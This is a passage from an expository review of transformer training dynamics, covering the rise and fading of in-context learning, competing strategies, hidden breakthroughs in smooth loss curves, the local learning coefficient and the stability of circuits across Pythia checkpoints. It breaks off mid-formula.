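In modular arithmetic, a general circuit eventually replaces memorised answers. But some transformers first learn to look up an answer in their input, then lose this ability and rely on what they have memorised, while their loss keeps falling.

### One question, two ways to answer it

In the character-labelling task used to take the induction circuit apart, labels changed with every sequence, so the network had to look up each answer. If every character instead keeps the same label throughout training, there are two ways to get the right answer. The network can still find the matching character in the sequence and copy its label, which is in-context learning. Or it can remember the character's label from training, which is in-weights learning. (Olsson and colleagues used "in-context learning" more broadly, for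 any improvement in prediction later in a text.)

Both strategies give the right answer on the training sequences, so researchers use unfamiliar sequences to tell them apart. The table shows four tests for a network that has learned that character P is 31 and character Q is 58.

| Test | Labelled examples | To be labelled | What the answer shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context | P is 0, Q is 1 | P | Only the examples can lead to 0 |
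| In-weights | R is 7, S is 90 | P | Only memory can lead to 31 |
| Memory with a hint | R is 31, S is 90 | P | Memory can pick 31 from the labels present |
| Flip | P is 58, Q is 31 | P | 58 if context wins, 31 if memory wins |

The flip test shows which strategy has more influence when the two disagree. The other tests can show that a strategy still works even if it has less influence.

### An ability that fades

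Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained 12-layer transformers on sequences of eight labelled characters followed by a ninth for the model to label. Three of the eight examples always belonged to the same class as the ninth, so in-context learning was enough to solve the task. Accuracy on the in-context test rose and then fell, while the training loss kept falling and accuracy on the in-weights test slowly rose.

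Earlier experiments in the same setting had stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked. Most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps. Checkpoints from only the first 1% of such a run, however closely spaced, would have shown only the rise in in-context learning.

Deeper networks didn't retain in-context learning any more reliably. With more character classes, it peaked higher and declined more slowly. When some classes were moderately more common than others, it peaked much later, but when the imbalance was extreme, it never appeared. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the fading and may have eliminated it. Weight decay also favours the general circuit in grokking, and Singh and colleagues describe the fading as, in a sense, the opposite of grokking.

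But the direction depends on the task. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) reports the same fading of in-context learning with handwritten characters, whereas in a task with sine curves the network relied on its weights first and on context later.

### A hybrid of memory and context

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the fading of in-context learning in a two-layer transformer without MLPs, which is small enough to analyze in detail. Each sequence had two labelled characters and a third for the model to label. The characters came from 12,800 classes, with 20 drawings of each.

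In-context learning again appeared and faded, but pure memory didn't replace it. In a much longer run, accuracy on the in-weights test reached only 0.08%, compared with 0.008% for guessing. But when one of the two labels in the sequence was correct, even if it was paired with the wrong character, the trained network ranked it above the other 98.7% of the time. The network was using its memory to choose between the labels in the sequence, a hybrid strategy that Singh and colleagues call context-constrained in-weights learning.

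The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences. Over this period, the network's answers on the flip test shifted from the label given in the context to the remembered one. If the whole period is taken as the width of the change, the relative width is about 1.5, so the shift was gradual.

### A shared second layer and a contested first layer

Both strategies use the same second-layer heads, which attend from the last character to one of the labels and copy that label to the output. The strategies differ in the information the first layer has added to each label.

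For in-context learning, first-layer heads attend from each label to the character just before it, as in any induction circuit. For the hybrid strategy, they attend from each label to itself. Singh's team believe this converts the label into a typical picture of the character it belongs to, although they couldn't verify this directly. In the flip test, the label 58 stands beside P. With in-context learning, 58 carries information about P, so it matches the P at the end and the network outputs 58. With the hybrid strategy, 58 carries information about Q, its usual character, so the P at the end matches 31 instead.

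To locate the change, the researchers combined layers from different checkpoints of the same run. When they put the final second layer into any checkpoint after the initial plateau, the network behaved almost as before. When they kept the first layer from one checkpoint and took the second layer from later ones, the network no longer shifted between strategies. The second layer had therefore formed early and its function hardly changed, while the first layer switched from one strategy to the other.

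A one-layer transformer learned the hybrid strategy just as well, so the strategy doesn't require two layers. But in the two-layer network, it depended heavily on the first layer. Accuracy on the hint test fell to 57.5% when the researchers removed the first layer's contribution to the second layer's keys, and to 59.3% when they removed its contribution to the values.

### Experiments on help and rivalry

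If the strategies share a layer, learning one might help with the other. Singh and colleagues tested this by returning to changing labels, which only in-context learning could handle. A network trained from scratch on these data got stuck on a long plateau, but one that started with the finished second layer from the ordinary run learned quickly. In-context learning therefore developed more easily when the data also allowed the hybrid strategy.

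That second layer came from a network that had once used in-context learning, which might explain why it helped. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with second layers from a run where only the hybrid strategy could work. Layers taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into that run still made in-context learning possible. Earlier ones didn't, and neither did later ones, probably because they had become too specialised.

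The competition between the strategies became visible when the researchers took networks from this hybrid-only run and continued training them on the ordinary data. Networks taken early in the run still briefly learned in context, but those taken later never did, because the hybrid strategy was already solving the task.

In-context learning wasn't a necessary step towards the hybrid strategy. When the researchers prevented first-layer heads from attending to the previous token throughout training, the hybrid strategy developed on almost the same schedule.

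They also checked whether the in-context circuit was already largely present in the random starting weights. They identified the three first-layer heads it depended on and retrained the network from the same starting weights without them. In-context learning still appeared, only slightly later, so other heads could do the same work. This supports the view that the circuit formed during training over the view that training gradually strengthened one ready-made circuit.

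### A model of two competing products

Singh and colleagues describe the interaction with four vectors trained to minimise

$$\begin{aligned}
L ={}& \left(\lVert a^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^*-a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\mu_1\right) \\
&\times \lVert d^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^*-d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2
+\alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2.
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, and stars mark target values. The vectors $b$ and $c$ stand for the second layer, which both strategies share. In-context learning also needs $a$, and the hybrid strategy also needs $d$. The first pair of vertical bars contains the in-context learning error, and the second contains the hybrid strategy's error. Because the two errors are multiplied, improving either strategy reduces the loss. The constant $\mu_1$ gives the hybrid strategy a long-run advantage,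 and $\alpha$ penalises the network for having both $a$ and $d$, which represents the strategies' competition for the first layer.

Suppose each vector is a single number with a target of 1, and $\mu_1=\alpha=0.1$, the values in the team's simulation. With all four numbers at zero, the loss is 1.1. If the network learns only the in-context strategy, the loss falls to 0.1. The loss reaches zero only if the network learns the hybrid strategy and $a$ returns to zero. If the network retains both strategies at full strength, the competition term keeps the loss at 0.1.

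In the simulation, $a$ has 20 entries and $d$ has 160. Longer vectors take longer to learn, so in-context learning develops faster. In the single-number version, the factor multiplying the hybrid strategy's error then drops from 1.1 to 0.1, so the pressure to learn that strategy becomes eleven times weaker but never disappears.

The simulation reproduced the rise and fall of in-context learning. It also showed the hybrid strategy briefly getting slightly worse, which the researchers then found in the real transformer's loss. These matches are suggestive, but the researchers chose the relative speeds and the strength of competition, so the model doesn't explain those values. Some simulated runs also never left the initial plateau.

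A better test of the model is its prediction that in-context learning will persist if $\mu_1$ is zero. In the original task, the hybrid strategy matches a drawing with a fixed label, while in-context learning has to match two different drawings of the same character. The researchers removed this disadvantage by using the same drawing in both places. In-context learning then persisted in the two-layer network and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer one.

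The details depend on the architecture. Two-layer networks without MLPs developed in-context learning with only one of the three position encodings tested. With MLPs and only five drawings per class, in-context learning faded and later returned, so it is hard to know which strategy the network would end up using.

### From a general solution to a specialised one

A general solution can also be temporary when all the available strategies use the context. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of 16 examples. Each example pairs eight numbers $x$ with a result $y=t^\top x$ plus noise. The eight coefficients in $t$ define a task, and each sequence uses one task drawn from a fixed set of $M$.

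The network can estimate $t$ without knowing which tasks are in the set, using ridge regression:

$$\hat t=(X^\top X+\sigma^2I)^{-1}X^\top Y.$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ contain the examples seen so far, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $I$ is the identity matrix. This general solution also works on new tasks. The specialised solution is a weighted average of the $M$ training tasks, in which task $t_m$ has a weight proportional to

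$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j(y_j-t_m^\top x_j)^2\right).$$

Tasks that fit the examples better get more weight. This strategy is more accurate on the training tasks, especially after only a few examples, but it fails on other tasks.

Carroll and colleagues examined 2,203 checkpoints from each run of 150,000 steps. With very few tasks, the network learned the specialised solution directly. With 16 to 128 tasks, its error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose as it specialised. With 362 or more tasks, it kept the general solution. The error on new tasks was lowest at step 2,570 for 16 tasks, step 9,200 for 64 and step 14,700 for 128. All three points fall in the first 50,000 steps, when the learning rate was still increasing, so equal numbers of steps don't represent equal changes in the weights.

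The researchers also used principal component analysis to plot the networks' predictions over training. For intermediate numbers of tasks, the paths bent towards ridge regression before turning to the specialised solution. Such bends can appear even in random data that change over time, and the two plotted components explained only 27.5% of the variation. Carroll's team still trust this result because the bends coincide with the turning points in the error on new tasks.

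The choice of checkpoints affected these plots. The full grid combined checkpoints every 100 steps with logarithmically spaced ones, which are densest early in training. The logarithmic checkpoints alone produced plots similar to those from the full grid, but the evenly spaced checkpoints, though there were about 1,500 of them, produced noticeably different plots.

### Accuracy against complexity

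Carroll and colleagues explain the temporary general solution as a trade-off. In a Bayesian model trained on $n$ samples, the preferred solution is approximately the one that minimises

$$n\ell+\lambda\log n,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, a measure of effective complexity. It is lower when the weights can change in many ways without increasing the loss. Since $n$ grows faster than its logarithm, accuracy matters more as data accumulate.

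For example, suppose the specialised solution has a loss 0.01 lower than the general one but a coefficient 20 higher. The formula favours the general solution up to about 19,800 samples. With more tasks, the solutions become more similar in accuracy. If the difference in loss shrinks to 0.005, the formula favours the general solution up to about 42,600 samples.

The measured coefficients partly agree with this account. The coefficient of specialised networks increased with the number of tasks and passed that of the general solution at around the point where the temporary phase began to appear. But it unexpectedly stopped increasing above 32 tasks. The theory implies that the general solution should always give way to the specialised one eventually, but with many tasks it never did. Carroll's team note that gradient descent isn't Bayesian inference and that they don't know the exact principle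 connecting the two.

The paper lists a single training seed and compares predictions rather than circuits. Its results therefore show the specialised solution replacing the general one in the network's behaviour, but the general mechanism could still be present inside the network.

### A race with two outcomes

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) examined the circuits themselves. They used Markov chains, as Edelman and colleagues had, but drew every sequence from a fixed set of $K$ chains with ten states each. The network could either use a statistical induction head to count which states followed one another in the sequence, or identify which chain had produced it and recall that chain's transition probabilities.

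The network began by counting single states. When the number of chains, $K$, was small, it then learned to recognise chains, at first from single states and gradually from pairs. Above a critical value of about 94 chains, it instead abruptly developed an induction head. Between this value and an estimated 7,000 chains, memorisation later replaced the induction head, and this took longer when there were more chains.

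To see what happens at the boundary, Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on the same 94 chains with different seeds. One group developed an induction head early, while the other still had none after 50,000 steps. In another experiment with 16 seeds, they varied the number of chains and recorded the strongest induction attention that each network reached. This attention switched from low to high around a critical number of chains specific to each seed, and few networks had intermediate values.

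These two groups show that the early competition nearly always has a clear winner, but they don't show how quickly the winning circuit forms. The evidence that it forms quickly is the steep drop in loss when the induction head appears. According to the team's theory, weak statistical patterns steadily strengthen the head's attention during the plateau, until the nonlinearity of attention produces the drop.

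### How a small lead grows

Gibson and colleagues explain the outcome as a race between subcircuits. Suppose the network's prediction mixes those of two subcircuits:

$$\hat\pi\approx\vartheta\hat\pi_a+(1-\vartheta)\hat\pi_b,$$

where $\vartheta$ is a gate between 0 and 1. If subcircuit $a$ gives the correct next state a higher probability than $b$ does, training increases $\vartheta$. The gate also scales how strongly each subcircuit learns. At $\vartheta=0.9$, the learning signal for $b$ is multiplied by only 0.1. If the gate adjusts faster than the subcircuits, a small early lead can therefore decide the race, even when the losing subcircuit would have been better in the end.

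Chan, Chen and colleagues had also used a gate to explain why in-context learning appears and fades, in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024). According to Carroll and colleagues, in-context predictions in this model are at first more accurate for rare classes, but in-weights predictions become more accurate once the network has seen more examples.

Gibson's team tested the race by changing the speed of each competitor:

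- They reduced the learning signal for first-layer attention to the previous state to a tenth, without changing the network's calculations. The critical number of chains roughly doubled.
- They told the network which chain had produced each sequence, which made memorising faster. The critical number increased about tenfold.

Both changes helped memorisation win at larger numbers of chains, as the race account predicts. Slowing the induction head is the cleaner test because it leaves the architecture and the data unchanged, so a fixed limit on how much the network can memorise wouldn't explain why the boundary moved. Supplying the chain's identity gives the network extra information, so that experiment changes more than speed.

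The upper boundary, near 7,000 chains, seems to depend on capacity instead. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the part that recalls the probabilities lowered the corresponding boundary about tenfold.

### Sudden formation alongside another mechanism

The induction head and the later memorising circuit in Gibson's networks also share part of the first layer, where both attend to the previous state. In the second layer, the induction head finds matching states, while the memorising circuit averages information from the whole sequence. The shared layer is not always the first, since the strategies in the character task share the second layer and compete for the first.

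A strategy can form suddenly and still coexist with another. In the character task, the second-layer circuit formed after an early plateau, and in-context learning soon dominated the output while the hybrid strategy was still developing. The checkpoints from 3 million to 20 million sequences cover only the slow shift in influence that followed, so they can't show how quickly either strategy first formed.

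The evidence comes from small transformers trained on tasks designed to allow a few known strategies. A language model may have many more, and researchers may not know which test sequences would distinguish them. Whether the hybrid strategy counts as a new mechanism is also partly a matter of definition, because most of its second layer was already in use and the first-layer heads that completed it had previously been used for in-context learning.

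## Stages that a smooth loss curve hides

The average loss of a large language model usually falls smoothly for almost the whole run, with few bumps to show researchers where to look. The average can be smooth even when it combines many sudden changes.

### A hundred jumps that add up to a slope

Suppose a network's test examples fall into 100 equal groups, each needing a different skill. A group's loss stays at 1 until the network starts learning that skill, then falls in a straight line to 0 over 20 steps. The network starts learning a new skill every 100 steps, beginning at step 0, in a run of 10,000 steps.

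Each group's loss goes from 10% to 90% of its total drop in 16 training steps, or 0.16% of the run. The average loss over all groups falls by only 0.01 at a time. It reaches 10% of its total drop at step 920 and 90% at step 8,920, so going from 10% to 90% takes 80% of the run. The noise in an ordinary loss curve would hide the individual 0.01 drops.

Real loss curves fall quickly at first and then flatten, and sudden drops can produce this shape too. If the share of skills still to be learned after $t$ steps is $10/\sqrt{t}$ from step 100 onwards, the average loss is 1 at step 100, 0.5 at step 400 and 0.1 at step 10,000. In another network, every group's loss might follow $10/\sqrt{t}$, with no sudden drops. The two networks have the same average loss at every step, so we can distinguish them only by measuring each group's loss separately.

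But if 20 of the groups needed the same skill, learning it would cut the average by 0.2 within 20 steps. So the bumps that researchers notice probably come from changes that improve many predictions at once.

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports sudden drops of this kind in models trained on real text. The researchers followed the loss on individual tokens in their contexts and fitted an S-shaped curve to each. They divided training into ten intervals and examined five tokens from each. Each token's loss dropped mainly within a limited stretch of training, and the timing varied widely between tokens. Because they picked tokens with a strong signal, these 50 cases show that such drops occur throughout training but not how common the drops are. They also published the loss histories of a million tokens, which should make the frequency of such drops easier to estimate.

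### Syntax first, then grammar

In an earlier study, *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) analyzed a drop that was visible in the average loss. They trained BERT, a 12-layer transformer that fills in masked words using the text on both sides. To find out how it learns grammar, they measured one of its internal structures and one of its abilities.

The structure was attention between grammatically related words. In "the gardener waters young trees", "trees" is related to "waters" and "young". For each type of relation, the researchers took the attention head that tracked it best and counted how often that head attended most to the related word. To measure the ability, they used BLiMP, a set of 67 tests built from sentence pairs. The model passes an item if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, so guessing would score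 50%.

In all three runs, the loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The attention score rose sharply at the start of this drop and then levelled off. The BLiMP score started to climb only after that, as the loss kept falling. The drop lasted 10,000 steps, which is 3% of the 300,000 the researchers analysed and gives a relative width of 0.4.

Chen's team checked whether their choice of measure had created the jumps. Both jumps remained when the team replaced accuracy scores with continuous measures, such as the amount of attention on the right word, and when they tracked progress by how far the weights had moved instead of by training steps.

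The order of events suggests that grammatical ability depends on the attention structure, but a comparison of finished models gives no support for this. Across 25 published BERT runs, models with more of the structure were no better at grammar. The researchers therefore changed the structure during training, by minimising

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda\sum_{i,j}\gamma(x_i,x_j),$$

where the sum runs over grammatically related pairs of words and $\gamma$ is the strongest attention between them. A positive $\lambda$ penalises the structure and a negative one rewards it. The table gives averages over three seeds.

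| Treatment of the structure | Loss at step 100,000 | Loss at step 300,000 | BLiMP at step 100,000 | BLiMP at step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 1.55 | 74% | 75% |
| Bonus throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 74% | 77% |
| Penalty throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 67% | 62% |
| Penalty for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 75% | 76% |

When the penalty was in place throughout training, neither jump clearly occurred and the models did worse on grammar. This is much better evidence than the order of events, although the penalised models still scored above chance, so they must have had other ways to handle some of the grammar. The bonus made the loss worse without a clear gain in grammar. The penalty may have affected more than syntax, because grammatically related words are often close together and the penalised models attended less to nearby words in general. Chen and colleagues accept that the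 real cause could be something closely associated with the structure they measured.

### A rival strategy

The penalised models' loss had its own early break, at around step 6,000. Chen and colleagues believe these models had learned to rely on distant context instead of local syntax. When the researchers masked a word in text segments of different lengths, the penalised models improved first on the longest segments and then on progressively shorter ones.

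The two strategies seem to compete. After the researchers lifted a brief penalty, the syntactic structure appeared sooner and more strongly than in ordinary training, and the loss at 100,000 steps was slightly lower. This advantage was gone by step 300,000. If the penalty lasted until after the rival strategy had appeared, syntactic attention never rose sharply. The models did worst when the researchers lifted the penalty while the rival strategy was still forming.

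The ordinary models improved on segments of every length at the same time, as if one large change had replaced the sequence of smaller ones. Chen's team warn that this may be an artefact. The ordinary models jumped later in training, when the saved checkpoints were further apart, so several separate jumps could have fallen between two checkpoints. The penalised models are also a real example of the averaging effect. After their early break, the overall loss looked smooth even though predictions at particular segment lengths improved abruptly.

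### Dividing the loss by direction

Separating examples into groups works well if each depends on one skill, but many predictions need several. A model might learn to carry a digit at one time and to add two digits at another, and both would lower the loss on the same answer. Naomi Saphra, who had also worked on the BERT study, addressed this problem with two colleagues. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, divide each example's loss by the direction in which the weights are moving. Their method, POLCA, has four steps:

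1. At regular intervals during training, find the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, leaving out directions already chosen. These directions are eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Discard any direction along which the average loss rose over the run.
2. For each example $x$ and direction $b$, estimate how much the loss changed between neighbouring checkpoints because the weights moved along $b$.
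3. Add up these changes to get a separate curve for every example and direction.
4. For each direction, group the examples whose curves have similar shapes.

The main part of the estimate in the second step is

$$\langle b,\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle,$$

the slope of the example's loss along $b$ multiplied by the distance that the weights $\theta$ moved along it. POLCA adds a small correction for curvature. Suppose the weights move 0.1 along one direction, where the slope is −3, and 0.2 along another, where it is +1. The first movement lowers the loss by 0.3 and the second raises it by 0.2. The example's own loss curve shows a fall of just 0.1.

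The researchers first tested POLCA on a three-layer transformer that added three-digit numbers. When they grouped output digits by their ordinary loss curves, the groups matched each digit's position in the answer but not whether it required a carry. In the group with the most carries, 51% of the digits required one. When they used POLCA, that figure was 97%, and the group contained 74% of the relevant carries.

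This comparison favors POLCA, because it produces groups for many directions and the researchers report the best one. Random directions also did well, and their best group was 90% carries. Much of the improvement may therefore come from dividing the loss at all, rather than from the particular directions.

The choice of directions mattered more for finding changes late in training. The ordinary loss levelled off at about step 1,000, and Kangaslahti and colleagues call a breakthrough hidden if it comes after that. They found hidden breakthroughs in 35.5% of POLCA's groups, 3.1% of the groups from random directions, and none of those from ordinary loss curves. To date a breakthrough in a curve $f$, they used the step $t$ that maximises

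$$[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)]-[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)],$$

where $\Delta$ was 100 steps. This formula finds the sharpest upward bend in a curve, however gentle that bend is. For a falling loss, the sharpest upward bend usually comes where the drop levels off, so some of these breakthroughs may have begun before step 1,000. The 35.5% is evidence that the model continued to change after the average had flattened, but it says little about how abrupt the changes were.

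The second test used a three-layer model with 40 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions that remained after filtering, 22 had at least one group that the researchers could describe with a simple part-of-speech pattern. One group consisted of the words "to" and "from" after a sentence's first clause. Along another direction, the loss fell for nouns in apposition (as in "Lima, the capital") when it rose for similar phrases in lists, and vice versa. Several groups changed suddenly along one direction while their ordinary loss stayed smooth.

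Kangaslahti and colleagues say that these sudden changes reveal concepts the model has learned. But a sudden drop along one direction could also come from a change in an existing circuit's influence. The curves also depend on which directions the researchers choose, and how best to choose them is still an open question. POLCA is also hard to apply to larger models, because it needs closely spaced checkpoints and analysing the Hessian takes a lot of compute.

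### Measuring how tightly the loss fixes the weights

The local learning coefficient, which Carroll and colleagues used to compare the complexity of two solutions, also offers a way to look for hidden changes without first grouping examples or knowing what the circuits do. It measures how quickly the set of good weights around a solution shrinks as one demands a lower loss. If $V(\epsilon)$ is the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the solution's, then for small $\epsilon$, apart from a possible logarithmic factor,

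$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\lambda$ is the coefficient. Take a network with two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and a solution where both are zero:

| Loss near the solution | Coefficient $\lambda$ | When $\epsilon$ becomes 100 times smaller, the volume shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2+w_2^2$ | 1 | 100 |
| $w_1^2$ | 1/2 | 10 |
| $w_1^4$ | 1/4 | about 3.2 |

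In the last two rows, $w_2$ can change freely. The last row has the lowest coefficient because $w_1$ can also move quite far before the loss rises much. At the solution, the second derivatives are zero in both directions, so a count based on the Hessian would not distinguish a weight that matters slightly from one that doesn't matter at all.

Nobody can compute these volumes directly for a transformer. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimate the coefficient by starting at a checkpoint $w^*$ and letting the weights wander nearby at random, with a pull towards low loss and another back towards the checkpoint. The estimate is

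$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left[\,\mathbb{E}\,\ell_n(w)-\ell_n(w^*)\right],$$

where $\ell_n$ is the average loss on $n$ samples, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the random walk, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the walk favours low loss. If the loss rises little during the walk, the coefficient is low. Strictly, the definition applies only at a minimum of the loss, which a network in mid-training has rarely reached.

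### Five stages in a two-layer model

Hoogland's team computed the coefficient throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and no MLPs. They divided the run wherever the coefficient's curve briefly flattened, then looked for changes inside the model that matched each stage.

| Stage | Steps | Coefficient | Evidence of what changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Rises | Predictions approach the frequencies of word pairs |
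| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Rises | Loss improves on common sequences of three and four tokens, and the model begins to need information about position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Falls | Two first-layer heads attend more to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Rises | Two second-layer heads become induction heads, and in-context learning improves |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | Settles | No significant change found |

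In LM2, the heads that would later form the induction circuit had begun to write to and read from the same part of the running total before any measurable change in the circuit's attention patterns or in the outputs. So a connection between layers is part of what builds up before induction heads appear. This fits the small-model experiments, in which each part of the circuit was hard to learn until the others worked.

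The division into stages doesn't show that any of the changes was abrupt. Each stage starts where the last one ends, so the stages cover the whole run regardless of how training went. The relative width is about 0.67 for LM4 and about 1.5 for LM2. Hoogland and colleagues also chose many of their other measurements after finding the boundaries, which makes it easier to find measurements that match them. Other seeds gave similar divisions, but the researchers present the run as a case study and say that a causal link between the coefficient and the circuits has yet to be established.

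The fall in LM3 is puzzling because, judged by the coefficient, the model became simpler just as it was building a circuit. In linear networks, saddle-to-saddle dynamics only add complexity. In a small transformer trained on linear regression, the coefficient fell for even longer, between steps 40,000 and 320,000. The model's predictions on typical sequences kept improving, but it got worse at unusually large inputs, which the average loss did not show. Many weights in its final normalisation layer also went to zero.

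Other models also learn simple word statistics early. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) fits models' predictions with simple statistics and finds that the predictions first follow the frequencies of single words. The weight on these frequencies then declines while the weight on five-word sequences grows. After the earliest steps, the simple statistics always explain at least half of the variation in the models' log probabilities. In the outputs, this looks more like reweighting than replacement, although different circuits could produce the same output pattern at different times.

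### Heads that drift apart

A coefficient for the whole network can show only large changes. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) calculated it for one head at a time, letting only that head's weights vary. They also calculated it on data other than the training text, such as computer code, to see what each head had specialised in.

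In the same kind of two-layer model, the heads' coefficients followed similar curves at first and then gradually separated. When an algorithm grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the heads' functions, which the researchers had identified by other means. Induction heads ended with low coefficients, while heads that had memorised many common token sequences ended with high ones. The model's two induction heads had nearly equal coefficients on ordinary text, but one had a much higher coefficient on code. Ablation confirmed that this head mattered more for repeated patterns of punctuation and symbols.

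At step 8,500, the heads that later became induction heads or previous-token heads were helping to predict simple token sequences. Some first-layer heads that had memorised such sequences began to forget them and to supply information to the second layer instead. By the end of training, a second-layer head depended on this information to close nested brackets and quotation marks. Wang and colleagues tested this connection by ablating the first-layer heads only in the input to the second-layer head. The ablation began to harm that head's predictions for nested brackets at about the expected point in training.

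A new circuit can form from heads that already influence the output. If researchers record only when a head first influences the output, they will date the circuit too early. The evidence is stronger for the changes in function than for the coefficient's exact values, because nobody knows the true values for these models. Wang's team expect the estimates to rank the heads correctly.

Researchers have since applied the coefficient and related measures to much larger models. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports work on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on a reward model (a network that scores other models' answers) with 9 billion.

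### What counts as a "phase transition"?

The local learning coefficient is central to a research programme within developmental interpretability that treats "phase transitions" as the main events of training. The programme's proponents argue that sudden changes are the most important to detect because people can't extrapolate from them as they can from slow ones. They also hope to understand a finished network through the transitions that built it. They claim only that enough of what a network knows arises this way to make transitions a useful way of organising its history.

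Critics object that an S-shaped curve is not a phase transition in the physicist's sense, in which a different state comes to minimise some form of energy. When several parts of a circuit depend on one another, their combined effect can follow an S-shaped curve without any such change, and critics suspect this happens with induction heads.

Proponents respond by distinguishing two meanings of the term. A dynamical transition happens within a single training run, as when a linear network moves from one saddle point to the next. In a Bayesian transition, a probability distribution over all possible weights can suddenly shift to another region as more samples change the balance between accuracy and complexity. The Bayesian kind corresponds to a transition in physics, but ordinary training follows one path through the weights and has no such distribution.

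The two kinds of change might still go together, since both depend on the shape of the loss. Hoogland and colleagues cite earlier work that found rapid changes of both kinds in small autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct their input. For language models, the link is a conjecture. In the usual Bayesian account, the coefficient rises at a transition, so the account doesn't explain LM3. Hoogland's team also expect changes in larger models to be more gradual.

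Some researchers use "phase transition" more loosely. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that the text generated by a small model changed in several ways around steps 230–250 in all five runs. The variety of misspelt words peaked, and fragments began to join into complete words. The paper calls this "phase-transition-like" because so many measures changed together. But these measures all come from the generated text, so a single improvement in spelling could affect every one of them. The change was fast, with a relative width of about 0.08 if it took 20 steps, but its speed doesn't establish what happened inside the model.

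Even if some changes count as transitions, it isn't clear how many there are. Rare transitions would leave most of learning unexplained, but if they happen constantly, detecting one tells researchers little. Proponents reply that transitions probably come in many sizes. They expect researchers to find the large ones first, such as the start of in-context learning, because these affect the whole network, and to need finer tools for the smaller ones. They admit that the programme could fail if there are only a few obvious transitions and many tiny ones that take too many resources to study.

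The sudden drops in loss on single tokens and along single directions support the idea that small transitions exist, although researchers have yet to trace most of them to a circuit. The idea is also hard to refute, because anyone who fails to find small transitions can blame the tools. A better test would be to predict a transition before it happens. According to Barez and colleagues, nobody has yet done this, and researchers using the local learning coefficient have mostly matched transitions to known events after training.

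## Circuits that change while behaviour stays the same

A language model can give the same answers at two checkpoints but compute them with different components. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for such changes in Pythia models of several sizes. They extracted circuits at all 154 published checkpoints, which run from the untrained network to step 143,000, mostly at intervals of 1,000 steps. The four tasks were the Anna-and-Tom task, choosing a pronoun of the right gender, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Models of different sizes tended to acquire these abilities after about the same number of tokens.

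*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main result of this work: each circuit's algorithm stayed stable over training, but its components and size could change.

Suppose the algorithm for subject-verb agreement is to detect whether the subject is plural, carry this information to the position before the verb, and raise the score of the right verb form. If two attention heads already carry the information and training changes how much each contributes, that is reweighting. If a head that had no part in the task takes over this step, training has reassigned one step of the same algorithm. If the model starts to reach the answer by different steps, it has a new algorithm.

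Whether a circuit or its algorithm seems to change depends on how closely researchers look. "Carry the subject's number to the verb" describes almost any circuit that solves the task, so an algorithm described this loosely will nearly always seem stable. Tigges and colleagues treated each MLP as a single unit, so they couldn't see one neuron taking over from another.

### Fewer neurons for the same grammar

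Yao's team studied subject-verb agreement at the level of single neurons, in Pythia-1B and in ten runs of Pythia-410M with different seeds. The test sentences came in singular and plural pairs, with a second noun between subject and verb, as in "The key to the cabinet". A model got a pair right only if it preferred "is" after the singular version and "are" after the plural one. Until step 512, the models always preferred singular verbs, so they got almost no pairs right. By step 2,000, Pythia-1B was right on 99.0% of pairs, and the median for the ten smaller models was 96.9%. By the end of training, these figures had fallen to 94.8% and 91.7%.

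To measure influence, Yao and colleagues used the agreement gap $G$, the average logarithm of how many times more probable the right verb is than the wrong one. For a set of components they computed

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G-G_{\text{avg}}}{G}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G-G_{\text{swap}}}{G-G'}.$$

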